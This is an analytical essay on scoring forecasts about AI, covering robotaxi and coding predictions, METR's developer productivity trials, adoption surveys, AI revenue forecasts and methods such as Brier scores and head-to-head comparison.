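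| General Motors, November 2017: commercial robotaxis in dense cities in 2019 | End of 2019 | None. Its subsidiary Cruise first charged for driverless rides in 2022 |
| Waymo, March 2018: up to 20,000 electric Jaguars, enough for a million trips a day | About 2022 | About 1,500 cars and 250,000 paid trips a week in spring 2025 |
| Elon Musk, April 2019: "next year for sure, we will have over a million robotaxis on the road" | End of 2020 | None |

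LEAP gave its members a baseline of 0.27% for the driverless share of US ride-hailing trips at the end of 2024. Zimmer had predicted that driverless cars would provide more than 50% of Lyft's rides by 2021. If Lyft's share was similar to the national one, his forecast was too high by a factor of at least 185, or seven and a half doublings. Waymo's figure of "up to" a million trips a day was 28 times its actual traffic in spring 2025, but that figure described what the cars could do.

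Musk warned that Tesla wouldn't have regulatory approval everywhere. But Waymo opened a driverless service to the public near Phoenix in October 2020, so at least one large market permitted such services. Tesla's problem was that its software still needed a human driver. When the company launched a small service in Austin in June 2025, an employee rode in each car.

Cruise failed for several reasons in turn. Reliability problems delayed its robotaxi service past 2019. In October 2023 one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked down, and California suspended the company's permits. General Motors stopped funding the service in December 2024, citing the time and money it would take to expand.

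### Amodei and 90% of code

At the Council on Foreign Relations in March 2025, Dario Amodei said he thought AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" in "three to six months". He added that it might be writing "essentially all of the code" in twelve months. The first deadline passed in September 2025.

Amodei didn't specify whose code he meant. In October 2025 he said the prediction was "absolutely true now" within Anthropic and some of the companies it works with. If he meant only their code, he was right or nearly right, though this relies on his own assessment. For the software industry as a whole, the forecast almost certainly failed. Google, a heavy user of AI, had said in April 2025 that well over 30% of its new code included AI suggestions that its engineers had accepted, and most companies were unlikely to have reached 90% five months later.

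Nobody measures the share of all code that AI writes. METR (2026) mentions that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, wrote about 4% of the commits (saved sets of changes) on the code-hosting site GitHub in early 2026. This is a lower bound for AI as a whole because it covers only one product.

AI can write a high share of code without people writing less. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, starts from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If people still wrote as much as before, AI would account for 87.5% of the total. Eight times the code also doesn't mean eight times the research. Assuming that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be, Kwa estimates that coding agents have more than doubled what an Anthropic researcher gets done, though some of Kwa's colleagues disagree.

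### Forecasts of how much AI would speed up developers

Claims about wide adoption often assume that a tool makes its users faster. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), METR tested that assumption and collected forecasts beforehand. Sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks in large open-source projects that they had worked on for an average of five years. The researchers randomly chose whether the developer could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, developers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

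The tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% interval, 2% to 39% longer). Ratio error suits these forecasts because each one predicts a multiple of the time the tasks take without AI.

| Forecaster | Predicted change in time | Ratio error |
|---|---|---|
| Economists | −39% | 0.67 |
| Machine-learning experts | −38% | 0.65 |
| The developers | −24% | 0.45 |
| Baseline of no effect | 0% | 0.17 |

A forecast of "no effect" was more accurate than any group's forecast, and would have been even if the true slowdown had been only 2%. The developers came closest of the three groups, but taking part in the trial barely changed their minds. Afterwards they estimated that AI had saved them 20% of their time.

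METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer AI tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. With AI, the returning developers took 18% less time and the new ones 4% less, but both intervals include zero. METR considers these results unreliable, mainly because AI had become so popular that some developers refused to take part if they had to do half their work without it. Between 30% and 50% said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI, and one developer finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without it. The missing people and tasks are probably those for which AI helps most, so METR thinks the true speed-up is larger than it measured. A pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour probably also discouraged some developers from taking part.

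The later results don't improve anyone's score on the original question, which was about early-2025 tools in that trial, but they weaken the trial as evidence about 2026. The original sample was also small, and the developers in it knew their projects so well that AI had unusually little to add.

Other methods give much higher figures. METR (2026) had a language model read 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven of its technical staff and estimate how long the work would have taken without AI. The estimated time savings ranged from 1.5-fold to 13-fold, which METR calls a soft upper bound on the real gain. One reason the real gain may be lower is that people with a fast tool take on tasks that weren't worth doing before. METR (2026) therefore asked 349 technical workers about the value of their work as well as its speed. The median reported gain was 3-fold for speed and, depending on the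 wording of the question, between 1.4-fold and 2-fold for value. METR's staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains in value of any group.

### Open forecasts for 2027 and 2030

The same survey contains a forecast that can't be scored yet. The median respondent estimated that AI made their work 2 times as valuable in March 2026 as it would have been without AI, and predicted 2.5 times for March 2027. METR wants to ask the same people again, which would test whether they can predict their own future answers, but not whether those answers are accurate.

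LEAP has a better-defined question about the share of US work hours assisted by generative AI. It resolves by a future edition of the St. Louis Fed's study or, if that is unavailable, a similar study that an expert panel selects. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), who run LEAP, report a median expert forecast of 18% for 2030. According to *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2030?*, a play-money market on the same question, the medians for 2025 and 2027 were 4% and 8%.

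The forecast for 2025 was too low because the share had already reached 4.1% in November 2024. It has since risen steadily, to 6.3% in the second quarter of 2026. The table extends those 18 months of growth to the later dates.

| Basis | Late 2027 | Late 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 6.3% | 6.3% |
| Same number of points each year | 8.5% | 13% |
| Same percentage growth each year | 9.7% | 23% |
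| LEAP's median expert | 8% | 18% |

The experts' 2027 figure now looks slightly low, and their 2030 figure falls between the two trends. The trends use data that the experts didn't have in 2025, so this comparison doesn't show that extrapolating trends is the better forecasting method. A fair baseline for scoring the experts uses only data that was available when they answered.

The play-money market gives a full distribution, which leaves much more room for unexpected outcomes. Its median is about 24%, with a 15% chance that the share stays below 10% and a 20% chance that it falls outside the listed ranges, which stop at 50%. Few people have traded on it, so it is weak evidence of what forecasters generally think.

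The measure could stop tracking adoption before 2030 because it counts hours of work assisted by AI. An hour a worker spends with a chatbot counts, but a whole job done overnight by an agent may add no assisted hours. A world in which AI replaces a great deal of work could therefore score lower on this question than one in which people constantly use it for small things.

LEAP's median expert also expects driverless cars to provide 20% of US ride-hailing trips by 2030. Their share was 0.27% at the end of 2024, so it would have to double about once a year for six years. Murphy and colleagues report a third open forecast, that 15% of adults will use AI for companionship every day by 2030. An evaluator will need to decide in advance how to distinguish companionship from ordinary conversation with a chatbot.

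### Why adoption forecasts go wrong

After scoring a failed forecast, the evaluator can ask what the forecaster got wrong. Six causes cover most cases.

| Cause | Typical sign | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | The product can't work unsupervised even where the law allows it | Tesla's robotaxis in 2020 |
| Cost | The product works, but expanding it costs more than the owner will pay | General Motors giving up on Cruise |
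| Regulation | Buyers want a working product that the rules forbid or restrict | Software that reads scans without a radiologist |
| Complementary investment | Firms have the tool but lack the training, data or procedures to use it well | Small firms that use AI without integrating it |
| Demand | People who could use the tool see no need for it | Firms that say AI doesn't apply to their business |
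| Bad measurement | A new question changes the answer overnight | The Census Bureau's survey |

Measurement is the first thing to check, because otherwise the evaluator may try to explain a failure that never happened. In several early papers, researchers took the low Census figures as a sign that AI was spreading slowly through firms, and asked why workers had adopted it faster than their employers. Researchers at the St. Louis Fed think that gap was mostly an illusion.

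The other causes overlap, and assigning a failure to one of them takes judgement. California's suspension of Cruise was a regulatory action, but an accident prompted it. A shop owner who says AI doesn't apply to the business may have no demand for it, or may lack the training to see a use for it. In the Goldman Sachs survey, 77% of owners said more training and resources would help, and 74% of those using AI had no formal policy for it.

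If an adoption forecast was too early because the technology was unreliable, it may still come true once the technology improves. Better technology may not help if the cause was low demand.

### Would stronger AI remove the barriers?

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that most barriers to adoption will outlast improvements in AI because many of them lie outside the AI systems. Users have to learn new habits, which takes time but is fairly predictable. Organisations and laws also have to change, which is slower and much less certain. Air traffic control still runs on technology from the middle of the 20th century, even though everyone can see the drawbacks. They also point out that Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 essay about what 2026 would look like was remarkably accurate about the technology but not about its social effects.

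The opposing argument is that AI differs from earlier technologies because it can do some of the complementary work itself. Companies had to rebuild their factories to benefit from electric motors, but a capable enough AI agent could read a company's files, write the missing software and explain the new procedure to the staff. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027* with Kokotajlo, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor that many professionals already use chatbots in sensitive work without waiting for their institutions to adapt.

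Software development supports Alexander's side. In early 2025 AI slowed down the developers METR studied, and within about a year some of them wouldn't work without it. But few other occupations let people choose their own tools, test the results immediately and work without a regulator's approval, as developers often can.

The national figures support Narayanan and Kapoor. The length of software task that the best models can complete grew many times over between early 2025 and late 2026, while the share of work hours with AI help rose by only about half in the 18 months to mid-2026. In the information and finance sectors, the share of firms using AI did not change significantly between December 2025 and May 2026. This last result is weaker evidence than it seems, because a firm that went from using AI a little to using it for everything would give the same answer both times.

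The two sides disagree mainly about complementary investment, since both could accept that better models improve reliability and don't repeal laws. Forecasts of how many businesses fully integrate AI would test this disagreement better than forecasts of how many use it. In the Goldman Sachs survey, 18% of the businesses that use AI had fully integrated it by August 2026. If stronger models can do the integrating, that share should rise quickly over the next two or three years, including among firms that spend little on training. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, it should rise slowly however good the models become, and mostly at firms that have reorganised their work.

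## Comparing forecasters without merging the scores

A forecaster who understands why businesses are slow to adopt AI may be a poor judge of next year's benchmark scores. People who compare forecasters often give each one a single number, such as a hit rate or a leaderboard rank, but that number depends heavily on which questions the organisers asked.

Suppose forecaster R has an average Brier score of 0.10 on timeline questions and 0.30 on adoption questions. Forecaster S has 0.18 and 0.20.

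| Questions in the contest | R's overall average | S's overall average | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 timeline, 10 adoption | 0.150 | 0.185 | R |
| 20 of each | 0.200 | 0.190 | S |
| 10 timeline, 30 adoption | 0.250 | 0.195 | S |

R and S have the same average skill across the three rows. R is more useful to somebody who needs a date for a capability, and S is more useful to somebody planning for its use, but the averages don't show this difference.

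An evaluator should therefore report a separate score for each kind of forecast, along with the number of questions and the uncertainty. One simple measure of uncertainty is the *standard error*, the standard deviation of the scores divided by the square root of the number of questions. If R's adoption scores have a standard deviation of 0.25 over 10 questions, the standard error is 0.25 ÷ √10, or about 0.08. R's 0.30 could easily have been 0.20 on another ten questions, so R's weakness on adoption may be bad luck.

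### Errors that cancelled out

Opposite errors can also cancel when an evaluator pools different kinds of question, as they did in Metaculus's AI progress tournament, run for the funder Open Philanthropy. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) analysed the 69 of the tournament's 111 questions that had clear answers by June 2023. For each one, he checked where the outcome fell within the crowd's forecast distribution. If a crowd has no bias, outcomes land in the upper and lower parts of its distributions equally often.

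Over all 69 questions, they did. But the crowd underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and the number of research papers. It also slightly overestimated economic indicators, such as the market value of technology companies, though that could have been chance.

Prieto warns against concluding that AI's real-world impact lags behind its test scores. Some of the other measures had little to do with AI. One set covered the world's top supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations. Another measure, the number of new papers in a six-month period, depends on conference deadlines. Most of the questions also closed before ChatGPT's release or soon after it.

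### The AI Digest survey for 2025

AI Digest, a site that explains developments in AI, ran a more recent survey with a similar mix of questions, asking people to predict where AI would stand at the end of 2025. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports that 421 people answered between November 30, 2024 and January 20, 2025. Most had some experience in AI, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, so they were not typical of the public or of AI researchers.

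Epoch AI compared the median forecasts with the results. Some respondents also gave a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result, and the last column shows how many of those ranges contained it.

| Benchmark | Best score at the time | Median forecast | Result | 80% ranges containing the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
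| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 55%, then 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |

The respondents' ranges for benchmark results contained the actual result 81% of the time on average, almost exactly as often as they should have.

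The median FrontierMath forecast, 40%, was nearly right because errors in opposite directions offset each other. In late December 2024, while the survey was open, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 24%, up from a previous best of 2%. The median of the forecasts made before the announcement was about 30 points too low, and the median of those made afterwards was about 10 points too high.

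Four questions were about whether OpenAI would raise its risk ratings for its models. The one on persuasion became void when the company stopped rating that risk, and the other three resolved "yes".

| Risk | Median probability | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 60% | 0.16 |
| Model autonomy | 65% | 0.12 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | 30% | 0.49 |

The average is 0.26, slightly worse than saying 50% each time. That includes the question about the third risk, which Binksmith and colleagues expected in May 2025 to declare unresolvable too, because OpenAI had changed how it tracked biological and chemical dangers. Without that question, the average would be 0.14, a good result.

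On public concern, the median respondent predicted that 2% of Americans would name advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did. The forecast was 1.4 percentage points too high, which is a small gap, but it was more than three times the actual figure, a ratio error of 1.16. Cotra gives 1% for December 2025 alone, which would reduce the ratio error to 0.69.

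Epoch AI also compared people who expected human-level machines by 2030 with people who expected them later. On the benchmark questions, the first group averaged −0.014 and the second +0.059. Higher scores are better, and individual scores ranged from about −6 to 2. A gap that large would arise by chance 39% of the time.

AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that respondents' median date for human-level AI was 2030 and that their benchmark forecasts were about right, which it says would "naively" suggest that AI is on track for 2030. But people who predicted later dates did at least as well on the same benchmarks, so the results don't favour 2030 over a later date.

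### A twofold error on revenue

The survey's respondents were unusually optimistic about AI, but their median forecast for the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, about half the actual $30.4 billion. *Annualized revenue*, or *run rate*, is usually one month's revenue multiplied by 12. The ratio error is ln(30.4 ÷ 16), or 0.64, slightly less than the 0.69 for a doubling. Only 58% of the respondents' 80% ranges contained the result.

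Part of the error came from the survey itself. It gave figures that added up to $4.7 billion, but OpenAI's share of that total dated from August 2024. By the end of 2024 the companies' revenue was about $6.4 billion. A respondent who started from $4.7 billion and predicted $16 billion was predicting 3.4-fold growth, while actual growth from $6.4 billion was 4.75-fold. The ratio error then splits into two parts:

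ln(6.4 ÷ 4.7) + ln(4.75 ÷ 3.40) = 0.31 + 0.33 = 0.64

The outdated figure therefore explains about half of the error, and underestimated growth explains the rest. With the right starting figure and the same growth, the forecast would have been about $22 billion.

This calculation assumes that respondents multiplied the figure they saw by a growth rate. In the explanations that Epoch AI read, many respondents mentioned growth of two or three times a year. Cotra, who predicted about $17 billion, also concluded that she must have reached her answer this way.

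The survey's mistake doesn't fully excuse the respondents, because the question stated the date of OpenAI's figure. The question also gave the company's December 2023 revenue of $1.6 billion. Revenue then rose 2.25-fold in eight months, to $3.6 billion in August 2024. Four more months at the same growth rate would have brought it to $5.4 billion, very close to the actual $5.5 billion.

A high overall rank can hide a bad forecast on one subject. Cotra came third in the whole survey, although her forecasts were somewhat too high on nearly every benchmark and she "completely bombed" the revenue question, in her own words. Only one of the eleven questions was about revenue, so that miss had little effect on her rank. Her third place is therefore a poor guide to how well she forecasts AI revenue.

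A separate scorecard for the median respondent would look like this.

| Subject | Questions scored | Result | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores (timeline) | 5 | Two nearly exact, two too low, one too high | General progress in AI raises all five |
| OpenAI's risk ratings | 3 | Brier score 0.26 | 0.14 without one disputed question |
| Revenue (adoption) | 1 | Ratio error 0.64, too low | Outdated starting figure |
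| Public concern | 1 | Ratio error 1.16, too high | Which months to average |
| Technical approach (mechanism) | 0 | No score | |

### Revenue forecasts for the end of 2026

For December 2026, Cotra predicted combined revenue of $110 billion for the same three companies, with a 60% chance that it would fall between $60 billion and $300 billion. She calls this roughly a fivefold increase, but an increase from $30.5 billion to $110 billion is only 3.6-fold. An evaluator should score the $110 billion because she gave a range for that figure.

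With a few weeks left, the forecast looks good, but how good depends on the definition of revenue.

| Basis (billions of dollars) | OpenAI | Anthropic | Total | Ratio error of $110 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third-quarter revenue × 4 | 40 | 68 | 108 | 0.02 |
| Annualized revenue reported in the autumn | 50 | 81 | 131 | 0.17 |
| The same, with OpenAI's "annual recurring revenue" | 70 | 81 | 151 | 0.32 |

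The quarterly figures come from Bloomberg's *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). Anthropic's $81 billion figure comes from Ehsan's *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped* (2026). The totals exclude xAI.

The two figures for OpenAI differ by nearly $20 billion, though both are for September. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported annual recurring revenue of nearly $70 billion at the end of the month, while Reuters' *OpenAI trails internal fourth-quarter revenue targets, WSJ reports* gives annualized revenue of $50 billion. OpenAI's own measure adds revenue from active subscriptions to a yearly projection of recent usage, rather than multiplying a month's revenue by 12, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026), a republished Wall Street Journal article.

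The companies also count revenue differently. Anthropic includes sales made through cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some of those sales, as *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026) explains. If their revenues were close, which company earns more could depend on accounting methods.

Recent growth makes these forecasts hard even over short periods. You and Bye (2026) calculate in *An update on AI’s most important number* that the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic tripled in 2024, more than quadrupled in 2025, and rose from $30 billion to $105 billion by August 2026. OpenAI's growth then stopped, and its annualized revenue at the end of November was still about $50 billion, nearly 20% below the company's internal outlook for the quarter. Although OpenAI knew far more about its own sales than any outsider did, a forecast of no change was more accurate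 than its outlook over the two months to the end of November.

When revenue is growing quickly, judging a forecast before its deadline can give a badly wrong result. In spring 2026, *Situational Awareness: A Two-Year Scorecard* judged AI revenue to be well behind Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 rough projection of about $100 billion a year by mid-2026. It put the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at about $45 billion. By late August, their combined revenue had passed $100 billion. Whether Aschenbrenner was on time depends on which companies' revenue counts and how strictly an evaluator reads "mid-2026".

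### "What 2026 looks like"

Daniel Kokotajlo's essay *What 2026 looks like* (2021) is harder to score than a survey because it is a story that describes each year from 2022 to 2026 in detail, without probabilities. Kokotajlo wrote that he fully expected the real world to diverge from it quickly.

*Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) contains the most detailed grading, which covers 35 predictions for the first three years.

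| Year | Right | Partly right or unclear | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 19 | 9 | 7 |

The published totals for the last two columns are 8 and 6, which don't match the yearly figures. One person graded the predictions in about an hour, mostly by intuition, and some of the predictions were as loose as "The hype is building." The share that were fully right fell from 78% in the first year to 44% in the third, as one would expect in a story where each year builds on the one before.

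The grader had the impression that specific technical claims did better than claims about society. Narayanan and Kapoor share that view, and write in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that Kokotajlo conceded the point about social effects in a podcast discussion with one of them. Neither source scores the two categories separately, so the size of the difference is unknown.

Kokotajlo reviewed the essay with Collier (2026) in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. His review is detailed enough to show that "technical" and "social" are too broad as categories.

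- **Timeline.** He expected capable AI agents that could browse the web and work for long periods in 2025, and AI assistants to take off in 2026. Both dates held up well.
- **Mechanism.** He correctly expected developers to get better answers by letting models write notes to themselves and by combining several models. But he thought agents would come from training language models on games such as Diplomacy. Developers used mathematics, coding and web research problems instead.
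- **Adoption.** He predicted that hundreds of millions of people would talk regularly to chatbots in 2026. He now says the number is in the billions, so he was too cautious.
- **Wider effects.** He expected a flood of AI propaganda, and political groups splitting off into separate internets by 2026. He considers the first mostly wrong, though he is unsure how much hidden propaganda there is, and the second a failure.

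He also expected new chip factories to end the chip shortage in 2024, which didn't happen. The essay was therefore wrong about a technical route and physical supply as well as social effects. Its adoption forecast erred in the opposite direction from what a reader would expect on hearing that "he was wrong about society."

Not everyone who praised the essay is independent. Scott Alexander, who co-authored Kokotajlo's next scenario, wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that Kokotajlo "got it all right", before listing several exceptions. Kokotajlo had challenged critics to produce an equally detailed story of their own from 2021 that turned out more accurate. That is a fair way to compare two forecasters, but critics can check individual claims without having written a rival story.

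### The State of AI Report's record

The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, seems to show the opposite pattern. It makes about ten predictions each year and grades them the next. Its results by topic, published in July 2026, cover 59 predictions and count a partly correct one as half.

| Topic | Right | Partly right | Wrong | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry, including adoption and products | 7 | 1 | 2 | 75% |
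| Research | 9 | 2 | 5 | 63% |

The forecasters conclude that they are better at predicting technology and its builders than deals and governments. The sample is too small to show whether they also understand industry better than research. The gap in favor of industry is 12.5 percentage points, with a standard error of about 18 points and a 95% interval from roughly −22 to +47 points. If they were equally good at both topics, a gap at least this large would still appear about half the time.

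Three more predictions narrowed the gap between the industry and research scores. State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* adds the verdicts from the 2026 edition, which contained one industry prediction (wrong) and two research predictions (one right, one partly right). That brings industry to 7.5 out of 11, or 68%, and research to 11.5 out of 18, or 64%.

The topics also don't match the three kinds of forecast. The "industry" topic includes a prediction that a major AI lab would close and another about investment in humanoid robots. A forecast of how many programmers would use the software framework JAX is about adoption, but it has its own category, "tools".

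Forecasters who grade their own predictions are tempted to be generous. In 2021 the authors predicted that small models of a certain type would match the best accuracy on an image test with a tenth as many parameters. The model they cited a year later had about a fifth as many parameters and scored 89.53%, against 90.88% for the larger model. They counted the prediction as right, although the model met neither condition. They also counted a prediction that AI agents would surpass human performance in complex games as right because two research projects had made "progress in this direction". If an outside judge marked both predictions as wrong, the July score for research would fall from 63% to 50%. But the authors publish a reason for every verdict, so outsiders can find such cases.

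Giving half credit for partly right predictions adds another judgement. For the predictions made in 2025, the authors recorded two right, five partly right and three wrong. The score is 20% if partly right predictions get no credit, 45% with half credit and 70% with full credit. Half credit also lacks the guarantee of a proper scoring rule, because the authors gave no probabilities for their predictions.

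### Same questions, same dates

The safest way to compare two forecasters is to score them only on the questions both answered, which Metaculus calls a *head-to-head* score. In its *Comparing Forecasting Track Records for AI Benchmarking and Beyond*, one AI forecaster ranked 40th among the AI entrants but first when each was compared with a panel of professional forecasters. One reason was that it gave the eventual winner of a music award a 1% chance, which ruined its average. The professionals hadn't answered that question, so it didn't count in the comparison with them.

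The forecasts should also date from the same time. On Metaculus's copy of the AI Digest questions, the *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey*, the crowd's revenue forecast was $20.6 billion, closer to the actual figure than the survey's $16 billion. But people on Metaculus could keep updating their forecasts after the survey closed, so they may have been closer because they had later information.

Answering even a few weeks later can affect a forecaster's ranking. AI Futures Project reports that Kokotajlo came 41st of 413 in the survey, but 8th of the 138 who answered before the o3 announcement. The other 33 of the top 41 therefore answered afterwards, so 12% of the later group placed in the top 41, compared with 6% of the earlier group. Lifland, who chose the scoring method and decided how questions resolved, kept his own entry off the public rankings by staying anonymous.

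### Difficulty and skipped questions

When forecasters answered different questions, an evaluator has to adjust for difficulty. One method is to subtract everyone's average score on the same questions. Suppose T has a Brier score of 0.10 on questions where the average is 0.08, and U has 0.20 on questions where the average is 0.25. U did 0.05 better than average and T did 0.02 worse, so U ranks higher after the adjustment, even though T has the better raw score.

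This adjustment works only if the people who set the two averages were equally good. ForecastBench, which compares AI forecasters with people, relies on this kind of adjustment because its human experts answered their questions in 2024 and newer AI systems answer different ones. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* calls this a serious attempt at a real problem but points out that the comparison is still partly an extrapolation. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the result.

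A low score alone can't show whether the questions were hard. In the 2023 analysis, the Metaculus crowd averaged 0.70 on questions about AI progress and 2.17 on all of the site's questions with numerical answers. Higher scores are better, and spreading probability evenly scores zero. Prieto suggests that the AI questions may have been harder, or that people may have put less effort into them.

Judges can also rate difficulty by hand. The grader of Kokotajlo's essay multiplied a correctness score from 0 to 2 by a difficulty score from 1 to 5. The result is hard to interpret, because a near miss on the hardest kind of prediction scores 5, while a fully correct prediction that matched expert consensus (difficulty 2) scores only 4.

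Skipped questions create a similar problem. Every question in the AI Digest survey was optional, and 380 people answered the RE-Bench question but only 317 answered the revenue question. Anyone who skipped revenue avoided the question that most people got wrong. An evaluator can fill each gap with the median forecast and score it like any other answer.

### Baselines

In the AI Digest survey, respondents had a ratio error of 0.64 on revenue, much better than the 1.87 that a "no change" baseline would have had. On public concern, their error was 1.16, much worse than the 0.33 they would have had by predicting no change from 0.45%. Averaging the two errors would suggest modest skill at both, which is a reason to score even these two questions about AI's real-world effects separately.

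Baselines also matter for the State of AI Report. The report says that most of its predictions are about unlikely events, and that always predicting nothing unusual would score well but be uninformative. If so, getting 57% right could be impressive, but nobody can tell how impressive without a probability for each event.

### Questions that turn on one event

The AI Digest survey's five benchmark results are not five independent tests of skill, since one better model can raise them all. Metaculus proposes giving each question in a group of *N* logically related questions a weight of

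log₂(*N* + 1) / (*N* + 1)

One formula for weighting related questions gives three of them a weight of 0.5 each, so together they count as 1.5 questions. Metaculus designed it for questions such as "Will it exceed 1?" and "Will it exceed 2?", but it also gives a rough adjustment for benchmarks. Five related questions would count as about 2.2. If their scores had a standard deviation of 0.25, the standard error of their average would be 0.17, rather than the 0.11 for five independent questions.

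The choice of weights can change a ranking considerably. In Metaculus's tournament, one AI forecaster fell from 18th to 36th when the weights were applied, even though it had answered more than 100 questions. Organisers should set the weights before the results are known, because someone who knows the results can usually find a method that favours a particular forecaster.

When there are many contestants, some can score well by luck, whatever weights are used. If 421 people each answered five unrelated yes-or-no questions by flipping a coin, about 13 of them would get all five right. To learn whether the top forecaster on one list is skilful, an evaluator should look at how that person does on new questions of the same kind.

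## When a forecaster claims to have been early or right in substance

With separate scores, forecasters can easily excuse a missed date by saying they were right about the technology. Sometimes this is true. No system met the strict version of Hinton's radiology claim within five years, but the systems that came closest used deep learning, as he had predicted. However, almost anyone who has missed a date can say something similar, and experts have long done so.

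### How experts defended failed predictions

The best evidence comes from a project that Philip Tetlock ran for almost 20 years and described in his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*. According to Cato Unbound's *About this Issue*, about 280 economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists took part anonymously. Collins, in *Expert Political judgment*, explains that each expert rated three possible outcomes from 0 to 10, with the ratings adding up to 10. A question might ask whether GDP growth would be below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%. Because their ratings were on record, experts could hardly deny what they had predicted, but they could still argue about what the result meant.

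LeCompte, in *Expert Political Judgment*, a chapter-by-chapter review of the book, lists seven defences that they used.

| Defence | How it might sound after a failed AI forecast |
|---|---|
| The test was flawed | "That benchmark never measured what I meant." |
| An outside shock | "Nobody could have foreseen the export ban." |
| It almost happened | "I said 90%, and the model got 88%." |
| Just off on timing | "It will happen in 2029 instead." |
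| The future is unpredictable | "Nobody can forecast AI." |
| It was the right mistake | "Better to warn too early than too late." |
| Bad luck | "A 70% forecast fails three times in ten." |

Any of these can be true. Tetlock tested whether experts used them too freely by comparing how much outcomes changed the experts' confidence in their theories with how much they should have under Bayes' theorem. Suppose an expert is 80% confident in a theory, and something happens that was three times as likely if the theory is wrong as if it is right. The expert's confidence should fall to 57%.

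Tetlock divided the experts into "hedgehogs", who explain most things by one big idea, and "foxes", who draw on many ideas and criticise their own. After a failed prediction, foxes made 59% of the change that the theorem required and hedgehogs 19%. In the example, a typical fox would end up at about 67% and a typical hedgehog at 76%. After a successful prediction, foxes made 60% of the required change and hedgehogs 80%. Foxes underreacted almost equally to successes and failures, while hedgehogs gave their successes about four times as much weight as their failures.

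Tetlock also tried giving partial credit for near misses. This narrowed the accuracy gap between foxes and hedgehogs, because hedgehogs had more misses to excuse, but the credit had to be implausibly generous to close it. Experts tended to remember their own forecasts as more accurate than they were, and other people's as less accurate. An evaluator therefore shouldn't rely on forecasters' memories of what they "really" predicted.

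### When the defence is fair

A claim that survives a missed date deserves credit if it passes four tests.

1. The forecaster stated it separately before the outcome was known.
2. It could have failed by now. "AI will eventually drive cars" could not.
3. Rivals denied it, or at least gave it a much lower probability.
4. The forecaster still counts the missed date as a miss.

Hinton's claim about deep learning passes the first two tests, because he named the method in 2016 and another method could have succeeded instead. It does less well on the third, because deep learning had already beaten most other approaches to computer vision by then and few of his colleagues would have disagreed with him. He was right about the method but deserves little credit over his rivals for it.

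Forecasters who give probabilities for several dates don't need the timing defence. Suppose V gave an event an 80% chance by the end of 2025 and 95% by the end of 2030, W gave it 10% and 30%, and it happened in mid-2027. On the 2025 question, V gets a Brier score of 0.64 and W gets 0.01. On the 2030 question, V gets 0.0025 and W gets 0.49. V's 2030 score already includes all the credit for being "early but right", so adding more would count it twice. If V had given only the 2025 probability, 0.64 would be V's only score.

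The defense "it almost happened" works best for forecasts of a quantity. If someone predicted a test score of 90% and the result is 88%, they were only two points off. If they instead gave a 95% chance to a score of at least 90%, the forecast failed and gets a Brier score of 0.90. Forecasters seldom ask for narrow successes to be discounted, but an evaluator who forgives narrow failures should do that too.

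### The same tests for critics

Critics also overreach, most often by treating a missed date as proof that the technical approach doesn't work. A miss is weak evidence against the approach unless its supporters were confident of the date. If supporters gave AGI a 30% chance of arriving by then and doubters gave it 10%, its failure to arrive favours the doubters by only 1.3 to 1.

Another common mistake is to treat a setback in adoption as proof that the technology isn't capable. The Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024) suggested that sceptics felt validated when authorities ordered robotaxis off the streets of San Francisco. California had suspended one company, Cruise, after an accident. This bore out predictions of trouble with safety or regulators, but it did not show that driverless taxis couldn't work, and Cruise's rival Waymo went on expanding its paid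 driverless service.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks makes a similar leap about radiology. Brooks (2025) answers Hinton's prediction by writing that deep learning still isn't better than radiologists, and that "we need more radiologists than ever". The demand for radiologists counts against Hinton's advice but is weak evidence of how well software reads scans. Brooks also argues that radiologists understand anomalies through causal reasoning, but that claim about capability needs its own test.

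### Brooks's predictions of 2018

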